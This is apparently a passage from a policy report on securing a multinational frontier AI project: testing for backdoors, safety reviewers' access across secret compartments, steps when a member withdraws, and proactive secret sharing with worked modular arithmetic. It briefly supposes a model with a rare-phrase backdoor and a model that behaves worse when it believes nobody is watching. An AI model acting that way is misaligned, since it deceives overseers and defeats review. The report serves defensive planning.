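Even in a flawless enclave, tests can miss things. If a backdoor responds to one phrase out of a million and the five members each try 10,000 different ones, together they have a 5% chance of finding it. The owner of a component could also submit a clean version for testing and then run a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, where users can check that they are using the model that passed. The joint project could keep a private register that links each result to the hash of the version tested.

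### Does secrecy weaken safety review?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. Compartments could put a joint project's own reviewers in the same position. If the model-study team finds that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, the cause may lie in the post-training methods. Only B and C are allowed to read those, and they may not be eager to find a fault in their own work.

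Defenders of these controls reply that without them, reviewers would see even less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation is effective only if it protects the secrets of both evaluators and model owners. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* points out that companies refuse access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. It proposes letting evaluators study the internals through a standard interface on confidential hardware, with limits on what information can leave the hardware.

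The reply is convincing for tests that a reviewer can write down in advance, but weaker for an investigation, in which the reviewer follows one odd result to the next and may need to read code that nobody expected to matter. A joint project therefore needs a way to give safety reviewers access across its compartments. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, and the founding agreement could enforce this with a deadline. If the owners of a component haven't let a safety reviewer read it within five working days, the project would remove it from the main run until they do. The reviewer would accept the same restrictions as an integrator, and all five members would receive any finding of danger, even if it revealed part of the recipe.

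### When member C gives notice

Suppose member C decides to leave. Under a treaty, its withdrawal might take effect a year later, but its access should end on the day it gives notice. If C's 200 staff each kept exporting a megabyte per working day, they would take out another 50 gigabytes in that year. The founding agreement has to allow this early suspension, because otherwise C will say that it is still a full member.

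The project should then take these steps in order:

1. Suspend the accounts and door badges of C's staff, along with any AI agents they launched. Administrators should keep the accounts on file, because the access log refers to them.
2. Stop C's running and waiting jobs, which would otherwise continue without their owners. If other teams depend on a job, someone from another member can review it and restart it.
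3. Revoke C's certificates, the signed files that let its key service and code reviewers prove who they are. Other reviewers should recheck every program still in use that a citizen of C approved.
4. Renew the shares of the weight key so that C's share becomes useless.
5. Replace the canaries, since C's staff may have recognized some of the bait files. The project should keep a record of the old marked copies, which could later identify a leak from C.
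6. Use the access log to list every component, summary, result and exported file that C's staff have seen since they joined the project.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend that departing employees return their devices, confirm that they have deleted any data in personal accounts, and be reminded of their secrecy agreements. The confirmation is weak evidence, since both Google's Linwei Ding and the engineer xAI accused signed similar statements. The members should rehearse and time all six steps once a year, because a forgotten account is much easier to find in a drill.

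### Making C's old key share useless

In the small example of secret sharing, the weight key is 29, and any three of the five members can recover it. C's share is 28, and nobody can make C forget it. If the shares stay the same, C needs only two more. It could break into A's key service in March and B's in September, then calculate

3 × 51 − 3 × 83 + 28 = −68

which is 29 modulo 97. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *Pivot*, describe this kind of attacker, who never controls enough services at one time but collects enough shares over the years.

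*Proactive secret sharing*, published by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues in 1995, describes a remedy. The members add a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the key. Each of the four remaining members chooses one such polynomial and sends every other member only its value at that member's x, so nobody knows the sum of the four. Suppose that sum is 6x + 30x².

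| Member | Old share | Amount added (mod 97) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 36 | 87 |
| B | 83 | 35 | 21 |
| D | 80 | 19 | 2 |
| E | 45 | 4 | 49 |

Any three of the new shares still give the key. For A, B and D, the multipliers are 35, −2 and 65, so the sum is 3,045 − 42 + 130 = 3,133, which leaves a remainder of 29. If C now steals the new shares of A and B and combines them with its old one, it gets

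3 × 87 − 3 × 21 + 28 = 226

which leaves a remainder of 32, the wrong key.

The remaining members also have to erase their old shares, including backups, because any three old shares would still reveal the key. They must erase the random polynomials too, because anyone who knew that the total at x = 3 was 94 could update C's share to 25 and make it work again.

A member can't prove that it has erased a number, so the project should also re-encrypt the weights under a new key. At one gigabyte per second, this takes about four hours for a full 14-terabyte checkpoint and about 16 days for a hundred. The project should renew the shares first, since that is much faster.

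With four members left, one can refuse to cooperate without blocking the others. If a second member leaves, all three remaining members must agree every time. Sharma and Srivastava describe how members can pass the same key to a new group with a different threshold, but lowering the threshold to two would let two colluding members decrypt the weights.

### Gaps that the departure opens

C's departure also leaves only A able to read the optimizer and only B able to read the post-training methods. No other member's staff can replace C's without giving some pair of members the whole recipe. If D starts reading the optimizer, for example, B and D together have all of it. With four members and two readers for each part, the project must divide the recipe into six parts instead of four to prevent this for every pair. Until it has done so, specialists from the secretariat could take C's place.

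If the host state leaves, the other four can't suspend anyone, because the host controls the building. If their key services withhold the key, the main run will stop at its next interruption, probably within hours, but any server still running will hold the key. The others also need encrypted checkpoints on their own territory, or they would lose the model along with the cluster.

### What the project can't take back

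None of these steps affects what C already has. Its government keeps every file its staff exported and can train a model on the answers they collected. If anyone copied the weights in readable form, C can run them indefinitely, whatever happens to the key.

C's researchers also keep what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realize that something they know is a secret. Limits on later employment can stop a researcher from joining a competitor, but C's government is unlikely to enforce them against its own laboratory.

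The remaining members could stop using the optimizer that C's staff know, but they would lose its benefits while C kept them. They would do better to keep using it and seal the next improvement.
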